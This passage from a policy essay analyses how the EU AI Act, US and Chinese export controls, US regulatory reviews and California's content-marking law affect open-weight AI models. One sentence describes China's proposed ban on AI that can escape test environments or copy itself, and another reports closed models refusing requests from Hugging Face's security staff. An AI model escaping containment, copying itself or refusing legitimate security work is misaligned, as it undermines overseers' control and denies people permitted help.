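The Commission's 2021 proposal came with an impact assessment, the EU's equivalent of the analysis that Circular A-4 requires. The Commission estimated that the rules would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that checking compliance could add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs equal between 5% and 9% of the system's price. Users would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The European Commission (2025) still cites an estimate from that time that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

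The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, argued in July 2021 that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that the critics had misused the study's figures. The study had found extra costs of up to 17%, but only for high-risk systems, and only for companies that had none of the required practices in place. If 5% to 15% of AI systems are high-risk, as the Commission expected, even 17% comes to between 0.9% and 2.6% of all spending on AI. The critics' argument was stronger for small companies, because the fixed cost of setting up a quality management system can be heavy for them.

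None of these estimates covers the rules on general-purpose models, because those rules were not in the proposal. A 2016 agreement between the EU institutions lets Parliament and the national governments decide whether to assess their own substantial amendments. Neither appears to have published a comparable assessment of these rules. The EU therefore seems to have adopted the 10^25 threshold and the open-source exemption without an official estimate of what the duties would cost, how much harm they would prevent, or how many open developers the exemption would help.

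An assessment could at least have compared no exemption, the partial exemption that lawmakers chose, and a full exemption below the threshold. The most important missing figure is the cost of the documentation. If it is a few thousand euros, the exemption hardly affects anyone's decision to publish, but if it is several hundred thousand, some small developers can afford to release a model in Europe only if their licence passes the strict test.

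### An economic model of the definition

Economists can study such a definition without knowing these costs. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, treat it as a game between two companies. A "generalist" owns a base model, and a "specialist" fine-tunes it for a particular market. The regulator moves first, by setting a minimum level of openness, θ, and a penalty, p, for models that fall short of it. In Europe the penalty would be the cost of the duties that a developer faces without the exemption. The game then has three steps:

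1. The companies agree how to split the revenue, with a share δ for the generalist.
2. The generalist chooses how open to make the model, on a scale ω from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open).
3. The specialist decides how much to improve the model, from its initial quality α₀ to a final quality α₁.

Revenue equals the final quality. Openness makes fine-tuning cheaper but shifts the cost of running the model to the specialist. It also lowers the price the generalist can charge, while giving the generalist a reputational benefit worth a fraction ε of the revenue.

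The specialist's best choice is α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) ÷ 2, where c is the cost of running the model per unit of quality. For example, if δ is 0.5 and c is 0.01, the specialist improves the model by about 0.03 when openness (ω) is 0.1 and about 0.36 when it is 0.8. More openness therefore leads to more downstream innovation, though the generalist may earn less from it.

The generalist meets the definition only if the penalty is at least θ × (δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c) × α₁. The required penalty rises in proportion to θ, the strictness of the definition, and also rises with the generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model.

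Qiu and colleagues found that if the base model is weak, a moderate rule can make both companies better off, because the specialist's improvements create revenue that they share. If the base model is strong, the rule can still lead to more openness and better specialised models, but the generalist loses fees. If the definition of open source is too strict for the size of the penalty, the generalist keeps its model closed and pays the penalty, which leaves both companies worse off and improves nothing. If the definition is strict and the penalty is very high, the generalist may not release a model at all.

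Applied to the Act, this suggests that the exemption gives developers little reason to open valuable models. The EU's licence test is strict, but a developer that fails it only has to do some extra paperwork, a small burden compared with the income from a successful closed model. Above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, open and closed models have the same duties, so the Act gives developers no reason to open their strongest models. That is a defensible choice if those models are also the most dangerous.

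The result depends on several simplifications. Qiu and colleagues measure openness on a single scale, while the EU applies separate tests for the licence, payment and publication. They include only one generalist, so no rival can pressure it to open its model. They also leave out the harm open models might do to other people, so their analysis can show how a definition changes developers' choices but not whether more openness would benefit society.

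### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

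The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks. Chinese companies were among those contacted, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not named the recipients, so the number that publish open models is not publicly known. An open licence would not have exempted them from publishing the summary.

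Open weights make some of the Commission's work easier. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports that the Commission's research centre is testing Chinese open models on its own secure machines without negotiating special access. To test a closed model as thoroughly, officials would need the developer's cooperation or an order.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

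The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). It did not relax the rules on general-purpose models. The legal scholar Raposo called the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

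One amendment does affect open models. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The open-source exemption doesn't cover prohibited systems, so a free licence will not protect someone who offers such a tool in the EU.

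France and Germany pushed in 2025 to raise the 10^25 threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, but the Commission had not committed to changing it, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

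If the threshold stays where it is, ordinary open models will lose the exemption as training runs grow, and a 36-person unit will have to supervise all of them. If the Commission raises it to California's level, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 calculations could be published under a free licence without compulsory safety testing. As with SB 1047, basing the heavier duties on test results would ease both problems.

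### Models withheld from Europe

Some developers have kept open models out of the EU. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that can read images, released in September 2024, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, an open video generator released that December, excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

These decisions are weak evidence against the AI Act. Both companies acted before its duties for general-purpose models applied. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation, but its dispute with regulators at the time was mainly about data protection law and the use of Europeans' posts for training. Tencent also excluded Britain, which has no equivalent of the Act.

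There is also evidence that open models are spreading in Europe. LB.ua reported in October 2026 that a leading German technology company was replacing Mistral's models with Chinese open ones. In UDN's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*, Bertin Martens, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, said that some top European start-ups now train their models in the United States. He blamed legal uncertainty and a shortage of computing capacity in Europe. Training abroad does not avoid the Act, which applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market.

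If a developer clearly rules out distribution and use of its model in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. That company, rather than the developer, would then need a summary of training data it never saw. Small companies are the least able to obtain one, so some would have to choose a different model or stay out of the European market.

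Nobody seems to have counted how many open models developers withhold from the EU. Researchers could compare the licences and release dates of major open models in the EU and elsewhere, before and after August 2025. They would also need to separate the AI Act's effect from that of data protection and copyright law, perhaps by checking whether developers withhold models trained with just over 10^25 operations more often than those trained with just under.

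## US and Chinese export controls on model weights

The EU's rules apply to any model that reaches the European market. Export controls instead let a government decide what may leave its territory, or reach foreigners, without a licence. The United States wrote such controls for model weights in January 2025, and China published a draft in October 2026. Both governments excluded weights that are already public.

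### The US rule of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Most of the rule concerned AI chips, but it also created the first US export control on AI models. The new category, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as in California's SB 53. BIS did not believe any existing model had reached that threshold, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025).

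A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to any other country. The Bureau of Industry and Security waived this requirement for companies based in 18 friendly countries and territories, with conditions on where they stored the weights, and intended to refuse most other applicants. The control also covered weights that foreign companies produced on American chips. It did not stop foreigners from using a model through an interface.

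Three groups of weights escaped the control:

- **Published weights.** Technology counts as published if the public can get it and pass it on without restriction, so the terms of a model's licence could matter.
- **Models built from published weights**, up to a limit on extra training. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* puts the limit at 2.5 × 10^25 calculations, or 25% of what the best open model took if that is higher. WilmerHale gives 10^25 and 10%. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than either.
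- **Closed models weaker than the best published one.**

The exclusion of published weights followed existing US export regulations, which already excluded published technology. Oddly, BIS would probably have refused a developer who wanted to share closed weights with one trusted laboratory in India, but the same developer could have published them to the whole world without permission. That discourages staged release, one of the more cautious options the NTIA had considered.

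### A limit that rose with the best open model

The exclusion of weaker closed models worked in three steps:

1. Find the most capable published model, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks.
2. Estimate how many calculations it would take to train a model that capable.
3. Free every closed model trained with fewer.

At first this had no effect, because Meta's largest open model of the time had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations to train, well below the threshold. But if a company in any country had later published an open model as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^26 calculations, the control would no longer have covered closed models trained with fewer than that. Developers could work out for themselves whether a model was still controlled or ask BIS to confirm it.

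BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal or divert a weaker closed model when they could download a better open one. This applies the NTIA's comparison with earlier open models to closed ones, and it is a sound account of marginal risk. Its weak point is that the rule relied on general benchmarks, so it would have exempted a closed model of ordinary general ability that could be exceptionally good at hacking or virology. The rule also set no ceiling on total risk, so each stronger open release would have loosened the control on closed models.

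### The evidence behind the exclusion

BIS chose not to restrict open models, writing that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models".

On the risks of advanced AI, BIS cited a February 2024 threat assessment by the US intelligence director's office and an April 2024 Department of Homeland Security report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. On the benefits, it cited one of its own earlier rules, which listed better access to health care, education and food, and help with climate change. These sources concern advanced AI in general, so they provide little information about what openness adds to the risks or benefits. BIS also described the benefits as arising "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions", which is nearly the opposite of publishing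 weights for anyone to download.

Six months earlier the NTIA, another agency in the same department, could not tell whether the marginal benefits of open models exceeded the marginal risks. The evidence BIS cited does not explain how the department then reached a firm answer. I think the conclusion was reasonable for the models of January 2025 because they were so weak at biology and hacking, but readers of the rule would have to take it largely on trust. By writing "currently", BIS at least showed that it expected to revisit the question.

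### Why the rule was dropped

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. It told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

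Those objections were mainly about chips. Most countries outside the friendly group would each have had the same allowance for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. ArentFox Schiff noted that India would have had the same allowance as the Solomon Islands. The control on weights was repealed along with the chip limits, before anyone had needed a licence under it, so the repeal is not evidence of whether the control would have worked.

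### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. According to the National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biopharmaceuticals. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26.

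According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the proposed bans cover AI models trained on "core data", meaning data whose leak could gravely threaten the state, and agents for highly sensitive uses such as the military. They also cover AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping test environments or copying itself. Items that need a licence include leading models, tools for finding software flaws, chip designs and large computing clusters.

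A leading model is one that meets any of three tests, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

- Its training took at least 10^26 calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

When ChinaTalk checked in October, no released Chinese model had used 10^26 calculations in training, and the largest total was about 2 × 10^25. Four models, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters. The calculation and parameter tests give different results because many Chinese models use only a small part of their weights for each word. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for example, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses about 95 billion at a time, as its name indicates. If Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), the usual rule of thumb gives 6 × (95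 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^13), or 2.3 × 10^25 calculations. If the model had used all its weights every time, the total would have been 5.8 × 10^26.

A parameter threshold therefore covers these models where a compute threshold does not, though a developer could avoid it by staying just under 2 trillion parameters. But Alibaba has announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion, so the parameter test will probably apply to more of China's best open models each year.

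### What counts as an export

Model weights don't pass through customs, so the ministries had to define what counts as an export. According to ChinaTalk, the interim rules require a company to register before it sells or licenses a listed technology abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ownership and control provision follows the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and Chinese officials later forced the companies to undo the deal.

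Running a covered model on servers abroad would also count as an export, according to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026). *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that letting foreigners use the model through an app, website or programming interface would not count as one.

China's proposed export controls would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. For other open-source work, the ministry promises automatic licences, which let an export go ahead once the exporter has registered it, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times.

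| | US rule, January 2025 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed, 10^26 calculations or more | 10^26 calculations, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking |
| Weights already public | Excluded | Excluded |
| Publishing new weights | No licence | Probably an automatic licence |
| Use through an interface | Free | Free |
| Status | Dropped in May 2025 | Draft, with registration compulsory since 16 October 2026 |

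The row on new weights matters most for the innovation commons. An American developer could have published a model without telling anyone, but a Chinese developer above the thresholds would have to apply to officials, who could refuse the application or leave it undecided. If a new open model was good enough at hacking to fall under the proposed ban, its developer might have no licence to apply for. Such a ban could prevent some of the harm that followed when other Chinese developers published weights without one, but it could also block the kind of model that Hugging Face's staff used to investigate a break-in at the company.

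The comment period ended on 15 November 2026, and the controls are still a draft. The registration requirement already applies, including to exports that were under way when it began. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before the final list takes effect. Doing so would speed up some of the spread of powerful weights that the controls are meant to slow.

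### What Beijing wants from the controls

The commerce ministry presents the draft as a safety measure. It says that criminals or other non-state groups could use the listed technologies to attack critical infrastructure and defence systems, and that AI must stay under human control. The proposed ban on strong hacking tools is consistent with that explanation.

Much of the rest fits that rationale badly. A top-ten ranking for usage could bring a model under control, although popularity is a poor measure of danger, and the same package covers solar panels. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that Beijing mainly wants leverage. On this reading, officials did not restrict interfaces because foreign customers who use them stay dependent on a Chinese supplier, while customers who hold the weights do not. ChinaTalk sees a mixture of motives, protecting both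 intellectual property and the state, and suggests the registration scheme is partly a way to gather data before deciding what to license. An analyst quoted in Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* interpreted the draft as a response to Western governments' demands for technological sovereignty.

These motives can coexist, and the draft may not reflect a settled view. Webster had argued in August that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for open source and cooperation in one of his four points and for security and controllability in the next. Open releases also benefit China by bringing foreign users, investors and staff to its start-ups. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is keeping open releases going while making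 clear that it can stop them.

If Beijing did stop new releases, a company like Airbnb could keep using its current models and switch gradually. Researchers and start-ups that depend on each new release would be affected sooner.

### Where controls can still act

Once weights are public, a government can still control some of what people need in order to use them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work after publication if they act at the right chokepoints. (A ban on Chinese open models, which some in Washington want, would act on imports instead.)

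The argument depends on the best models being large. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters needs 2,000 gigabytes of memory, or 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Webster estimates that the hardware to run the most capable models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. A model with 7 billion parameters fits on a laptop, so controls on data-centre equipment will not restrict its use, even if its developer distilled it from a far larger model.

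**Hosting services** run open models for customers who don't have the hardware. Officials could require these companies to monitor use, restore a model's missing refusals, or turn away certain customers. But many companies can host the same open model, so a customer refused by one could go to another, or to one in a country without the rule. Customer checks are also hard to carry out. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could have its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government later lifted the restrictions, but a similar order to the hosts of an open model would probably hurt lawful customers just as much and stop fewer of the customers it was meant to block.

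**Cloud companies**, which rent out the machines, could be liable under the 2025 rule if they helped a company outside the friendly countries train a model above the threshold and that company then exported the weights without a licence. They could still rent out machines for running models, which is what someone with downloaded weights needs.

The United States already limits which **chips** China can buy. The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?* describes new guidance meant to stop Chinese companies from buying advanced chips through overseas subsidiaries, though data centres that already have them can keep running. Chip limits slow both the training of future models and the use of current ones. Webster notes that Chinese start-ups short of chips struggle to serve their users while training the next model, and publishing the weights lets other companies do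 the serving. Tighter limits could therefore weaken Chinese models but give their developers more reason to publish them.

Help with deployment means the engineering that turns a file of weights into a working system. China's draft would restrict some of this know-how, including methods for making models run faster. In May 2025 the United States issued guidance that can require licences for some AI-related deals, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025). An army that wants a large, dependable system needs such help, while a hobbyist can use free software and advice from public forums.

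All four points are better at stopping people who need a lot of computing than people who need a little. Military planning and mass surveillance, two of the dangers that BIS listed, need a great deal. A hacker needs far less, as the cheap runs in the UK tests showed, and someone asking questions about a virus needs less still. A control strict enough to catch these smaller users would have to cover nearly every customer.

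The cost depends mostly on where officials set that line. In the first section's invented example, openness accounts for $500 million a year of expected harm. Suppose that checking a cloud customer costs $100. If the duty covers 100,000 customers who rent large groups of chips, it costs $10 million a year and breaks even if it prevents 2% of the harm. If it covers a million customers who rent any AI chip, it costs $100 million a year and has to prevent 20%, before counting the small firms and researchers who give up on renting. The narrow duty looks worth trying, but the wide one would need evidence that hosts and cloud companies can pick out a dangerous customer. Closed models refused requests from Hugging Face's own security staff, which suggests that these companies often can't.

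## The US search for existing rules that hold back open models

China's draft export controls and the EU's AI Act contain provisions written for open models. But most rules that affect open models don't mention them, and the lawmakers who wrote those rules may not have considered open models at all. Officials have to review rules already in force to find the ones that affect open models. The Trump administration began two such reviews in 2025, one of federal rules and one of state AI laws, while promoting open models.

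### What the White House wanted

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, has one section on removing red tape and another on encouraging open models. It argues that open models could become worldwide standards in parts of business and academic research, which gives them "geostrategic" value (quoted in FedScoop, 2025). The White House wanted these models to be American and "founded on American values", so the plan supports openness partly to gain influence abroad.

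The plan also called for a review of federal rules that hinder AI. In September 2025 the White House's science office, OSTP, asked the public to identify them in its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). ASME's *OSTP Seeks Input on Regulatory Reform to Support AI Innovation*, a summary from the American mechanical engineers' society, lists the five kinds of barrier that OSTP had in mind:

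- rules that assume human supervision or unchanging processes
- legal concepts that don't fit AI systems
- uncertainty about what a rule covers
- explicit limits on using AI
- agencies that lack staff or skills

None of these categories is about openness. A rule that assumes a developer can recall its product might fit the second category, but it would come up only if a respondent thought to report it.

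In one response, Americans for Prosperity (2025), an advocacy group that favours lighter regulation, began by arguing that rules written before modern AI can delay tools that would make government more efficient. That problem is much the same whether a tool runs on an open model or a closed one.

The search has few published results. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, treats the request as the start of the promised review and names no rule that changed as a result. It found that by 27 August 2026 the administration had finished a public output for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54.

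### The review of state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. According to Mondaq's *White House Executive Order Moves To Restrict State AI Legislation*, the Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include at least the laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and those that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and states with onerous laws could lose leftover money from a federal broadband programme.

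The Justice Department created its task force on 9 January 2026. Commerce missed its 11 March deadline, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). It had still not published its evaluation in June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

Commerce's criteria would be a poor guide to effects on openness even if the department had applied them on time. A state could ban the publication of powerful weights without requiring any model to alter its outputs or any developer to disclose anything. A requirement to publish a safety report is more likely to be listed, even though open developers can meet it about as easily as closed ones.

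The White House's informal pressure followed the same pattern. In February 2026 it sent a memo opposing a Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report some incidents. Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026) reports that the memo called the bill "unfixable" and gave no legal reasons. The bill's duties resembled those in California's SB 53, which open developers had feared much less than SB 1047's ban on risky releases.

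Fewer states have passed AI laws since the order, but the order may not be the reason. By mid-2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws that year, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026), though the total number of new laws had not fallen dramatically. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, says states have shifted to narrower bills partly because governors vetoed or derailed broader ones. In July 2026 an administration proposal singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026), which the state had already repealed.

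### A review in six steps

Researchers at Stanford and Princeton had described a more useful approach before either review began. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues argued that licensing and liability for downstream harm would probably hurt open developers disproportionately, and that some rules work better when applied further downstream. In their 2024 *Science* paper, *Considerations for governing open foundation models*, they made the most important point for a review, which is that a rule can burden open and closed models unequally without naming either.

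Officials could turn this into a procedure with six steps.

1. **List the rules that reach open models.** A search for "open source" will miss most of them. Officials should read each rule's definitions and check whether they cover someone who publishes weights, fine-tunes a model or hosts model files.
2. **Find duties that presuppose control over users or copies.** Verbs such as "monitor", "revoke", "recall" and "update" are a useful sign. For each one, officials can ask whether a developer could still carry out the duty a day after publishing the weights.
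3. **Compare what compliance costs open and closed developers.** If an open developer cannot comply at all, the cost is the value of the model it withholds.
4. **Estimate the harm that the duty prevents when it applies to open models.** The comparison is between the rule as it stands and the same rule without open models. A duty may be well worth having for closed services and achieve almost nothing for open ones.
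5. **Consider alternatives.** Lawmakers could exempt open developers, move the duty to whoever runs the model for the public, or give it an expiry date.
6. **Check again later,** on a fixed date and with data that somebody has agreed to collect. California's SB 53 already requires a yearly check of its definitions.

Steps 3 and 4 give the costs and the avoided harm in the net-benefit formula from the first section, but only for the part of a rule that affects open models. Judging that part is easier than judging the whole rule.

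### California's duty to mark AI-made content

The California AI Transparency Act is a good test of the procedure because its text does not mention open models. The legislature passed it in 2024 as SB 942 and amended it in 2025 and 2026. It took effect on 2 August 2026.

*SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of the latest amendments by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the state's plan. AI systems mark what they make, cameras mark real recordings, and large platforms show these marks to users. The duties cover images, video and audio, but not text.

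Three groups matter for open models.

Developers must put a hidden mark in everything their systems create or alter, apart from minor edits such as cropping. The mark must give the developer's name, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier, and be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult" to remove. Developers must also offer a free tool for checking content. These rules at first applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000, signed on 30 September 2026, removed that threshold, so the Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. The text published by CalMatters (2026) requires the mark only "to the extent it is technically feasible".

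The original wording, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, required licensors, the developers who let others use their systems, to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had disabled the mark. Many open models come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable, so their developers could not have complied. SB 1000 gives the licensor 72 hours either to end the licence or to send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to repair or stop using the system and report back. If it doesn't, the licensor must tell the Attorney General. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that licensors must act only when they know about an identifiable licensee, and have no duty to monitor anyone.

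From 1 January 2027, hosting sites that let Californians download weights or source code must not "knowingly make available" a system that does not place the required marks (CalMatters, *AB 853*, 2025). An earlier draft without "knowingly" would have forced hosts to test every upload.

### Where the duties assume control

The second and third steps of the review show how differently the same text affects the two kinds of developer.

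| Duty | Developer of a closed service | Developer who publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mark every image, video and recording | Adds the mark on its own servers | Can supply marking software, but each user decides whether to run it |
| Offer a tool for checking marks | Builds one, or links to another company's in its app | May use another company's tool, but may have no app in which to link to it |
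| Act against a licensee who disables the mark | Cuts off access | Can send a notice or end the licence, but cannot delete the copy |
| Hosts must not knowingly offer unmarked systems | Unaffected, because nobody downloads its model | May lose the site that distributes its model |

The provision on checking tools has a minor wording problem of the kind a review should catch. The Act lets a developer rely on someone else's tool only if users can reach it through "the user interface" of the developer's own system, and a file of weights has no interface. A court might accept a link in the model card, but the Act does not mention one.

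Removing the million-user threshold brought in the developers least able to cope with this uncertainty. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so a student who published an unmarked image model and left it online for a year could in theory owe about $1.8 million. The student could argue that a lasting mark was not technically feasible. The committee's analysis does not estimate how many small developers the change covers or what it would cost them.

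The hosting duty could do more damage. Users can disable marking in almost any open image model, so a site like Hugging Face might be said to "know" that thousands of its models do not reliably mark their output. The law does not list hosts among those who owe penalties for each day of a violation, but if a court counted each model as a violation, a host would owe $50 million for 10,000 models. A cautious host might remove lawful models or block Californians. If courts read "knowingly" as requiring a specific complaint, however, the duty would work like the UK's takedown rule and do much less damage.

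### How easily users drop the mark

Closed services usually mark content while generating it or just afterwards, but users of an open model control that process. The code published with the first Stable Diffusion models added a hidden mark in a separate step that users could skip by deleting a line. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes the same weakness in open text models, whose users can switch off any mark that depends on how the software picks words.

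Researchers have therefore tried building the mark into the weights, so that ordinary software produces marked output. Some of these marks are easy to find. *OpenMarkX* (2025) points out that one method adds a component that many open models don't have, so a user can tell what to delete.

Ordinary fine-tuning may also weaken a mark, even when the user isn't trying to remove it. *OpenStamp* (2026) tested several built-in marks on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by retraining it on up to 60 million tokens of web text, about 0.003% of the text Meta had used to train it. Every mark became harder to detect, though the paper's own method held up better than the others. These results are for text, which California does not cover, and marks in image models may be more or less durable.

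Marks on closed models' output are fragile too. According to the committee's analysis, screenshots, file compression and image editors can strip them. People can also fake a mark by passing a real photograph through an AI system, which makes genuine evidence look artificial. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that the main industry standard, C2PA, makes tampering with embedded information evident but does not prevent anyone from removing it. Open models have the added weakness that their output can go unmarked from the start, whereas someone must strip a closed model's mark from each file.

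### What marking open models might prevent

The committee justified the Act by citing sexual deepfakes, scams and election fakes. Marks do little for victims of sexual deepfakes, but they may help with fake political recordings on large platforms that show users where content came from. They would probably not have stopped one of the committee's examples, a scam in which employees in Hong Kong sent $25.6 million after a video call with a fake finance chief. The new display duties apply to large platforms that distribute content, so they are unlikely to cover a private call.

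This example uses invented numbers to show what step 4 can add. Suppose fake images, video and audio do $1 billion of harm a year by deceiving people, 60% of it from content made with closed services and 40% from content made with open models. Suppose also that half of all marks survive editing and uploading, and that a mark that reaches viewers prevents a fifth of the harm the content would otherwise do.

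Closed services mark everything, so the duty prevents $1 billion × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2, or $60 million in harm a year. If only a tenth of the people making harmful fakes with open models leave the mark on, covering open models prevents another $1 billion × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or $4 million a year. If 2,000 open developers each spend $5,000 a year on compliance, covering them costs $10 million a year, not counting the cost of any models they withhold. Under these assumptions, applying the Act to open models costs more than the harm it prevents, though the Act as a whole could easily be worthwhile.

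If built-in marks improved until half of those users kept them, the benefit would rise to $20 million and the duty would pass the cost-benefit test. The result depends on a technology that is changing quickly, which is a reason to set a date to review it.

An exemption would send some people who make fakes to open models, as supporters of covering everyone could object, but those people can avoid the mark there whatever the law requires of the developer. The hosting duty answers this objection better because it makes unmarked models harder to find. Civitai's rule against photorealistic models of minors kept those models off a public site, but a rule that affects nearly every open image model would remove far more lawful work.

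### A cheaper design

In 2023 the team behind the *Science* paper warned that requiring content provenance from open developers could amount to a ban on open models, as AI as Normal Technology's *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* explains. California's version is milder because of its feasibility limit and the 2026 changes. A few more changes would remove most of the remaining burden:

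- An open developer would publish marking software that is switched on by default, and say in the model card what the mark can and cannot survive. It would owe nothing for what strangers then change.
- Whoever runs a model as a public app or website would have the full duty to mark, whether the model is open or closed, because that company controls the output.
- Hosts would remove a model after a specific complaint that someone had made or advertised it to avoid marking.
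- The hosting duty would expire after two or three years unless lawmakers renewed it.

Lawmakers came close to adopting the third idea. An earlier draft of the 2025 amendments banned tools primarily meant to remove hidden marks, but the final version dropped the ban and kept the broad hosting duty. The narrower rule would have been easier on ordinary developers. Lawmakers have also shown they can write temporary exemptions, since the Act doesn't cover assistive technology, such as synthetic voices for people who cannot speak, until 2029.

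The camera requirement may turn out to be the most useful part of the plan against fakes from open models. From 2028, new cameras and phones must be able to mark real recordings. Viewers can then look for proof that a recording is real, even if no open model ever marks its output. But people will take years to replace old devices, and a missing mark will not prove that a photograph is fake.

Repealing California's duty to mark AI output would save large companies less than the duty's full cost, because developers that also serve the EU would still have to mark their output. The chairs of the group that wrote the EU's code of practice on marking say the European rules align with California's, according to the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). A fair review would count only what California's rule adds to the European ones.

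### Whether such reviews are fair

OSTP asked which rules hold AI back, and Commerce had to look for onerous laws, but neither had to find out what harm those rules prevent. People who answer such requests report the burdens, which are also easier to measure. A company can calculate what it spends on compliance staff, but nobody has a similar record of the fraud that a label prevented. The federal requirement to repeal ten rules for each new one makes this imbalance worse, because it applies regardless of how much good the old rules do.

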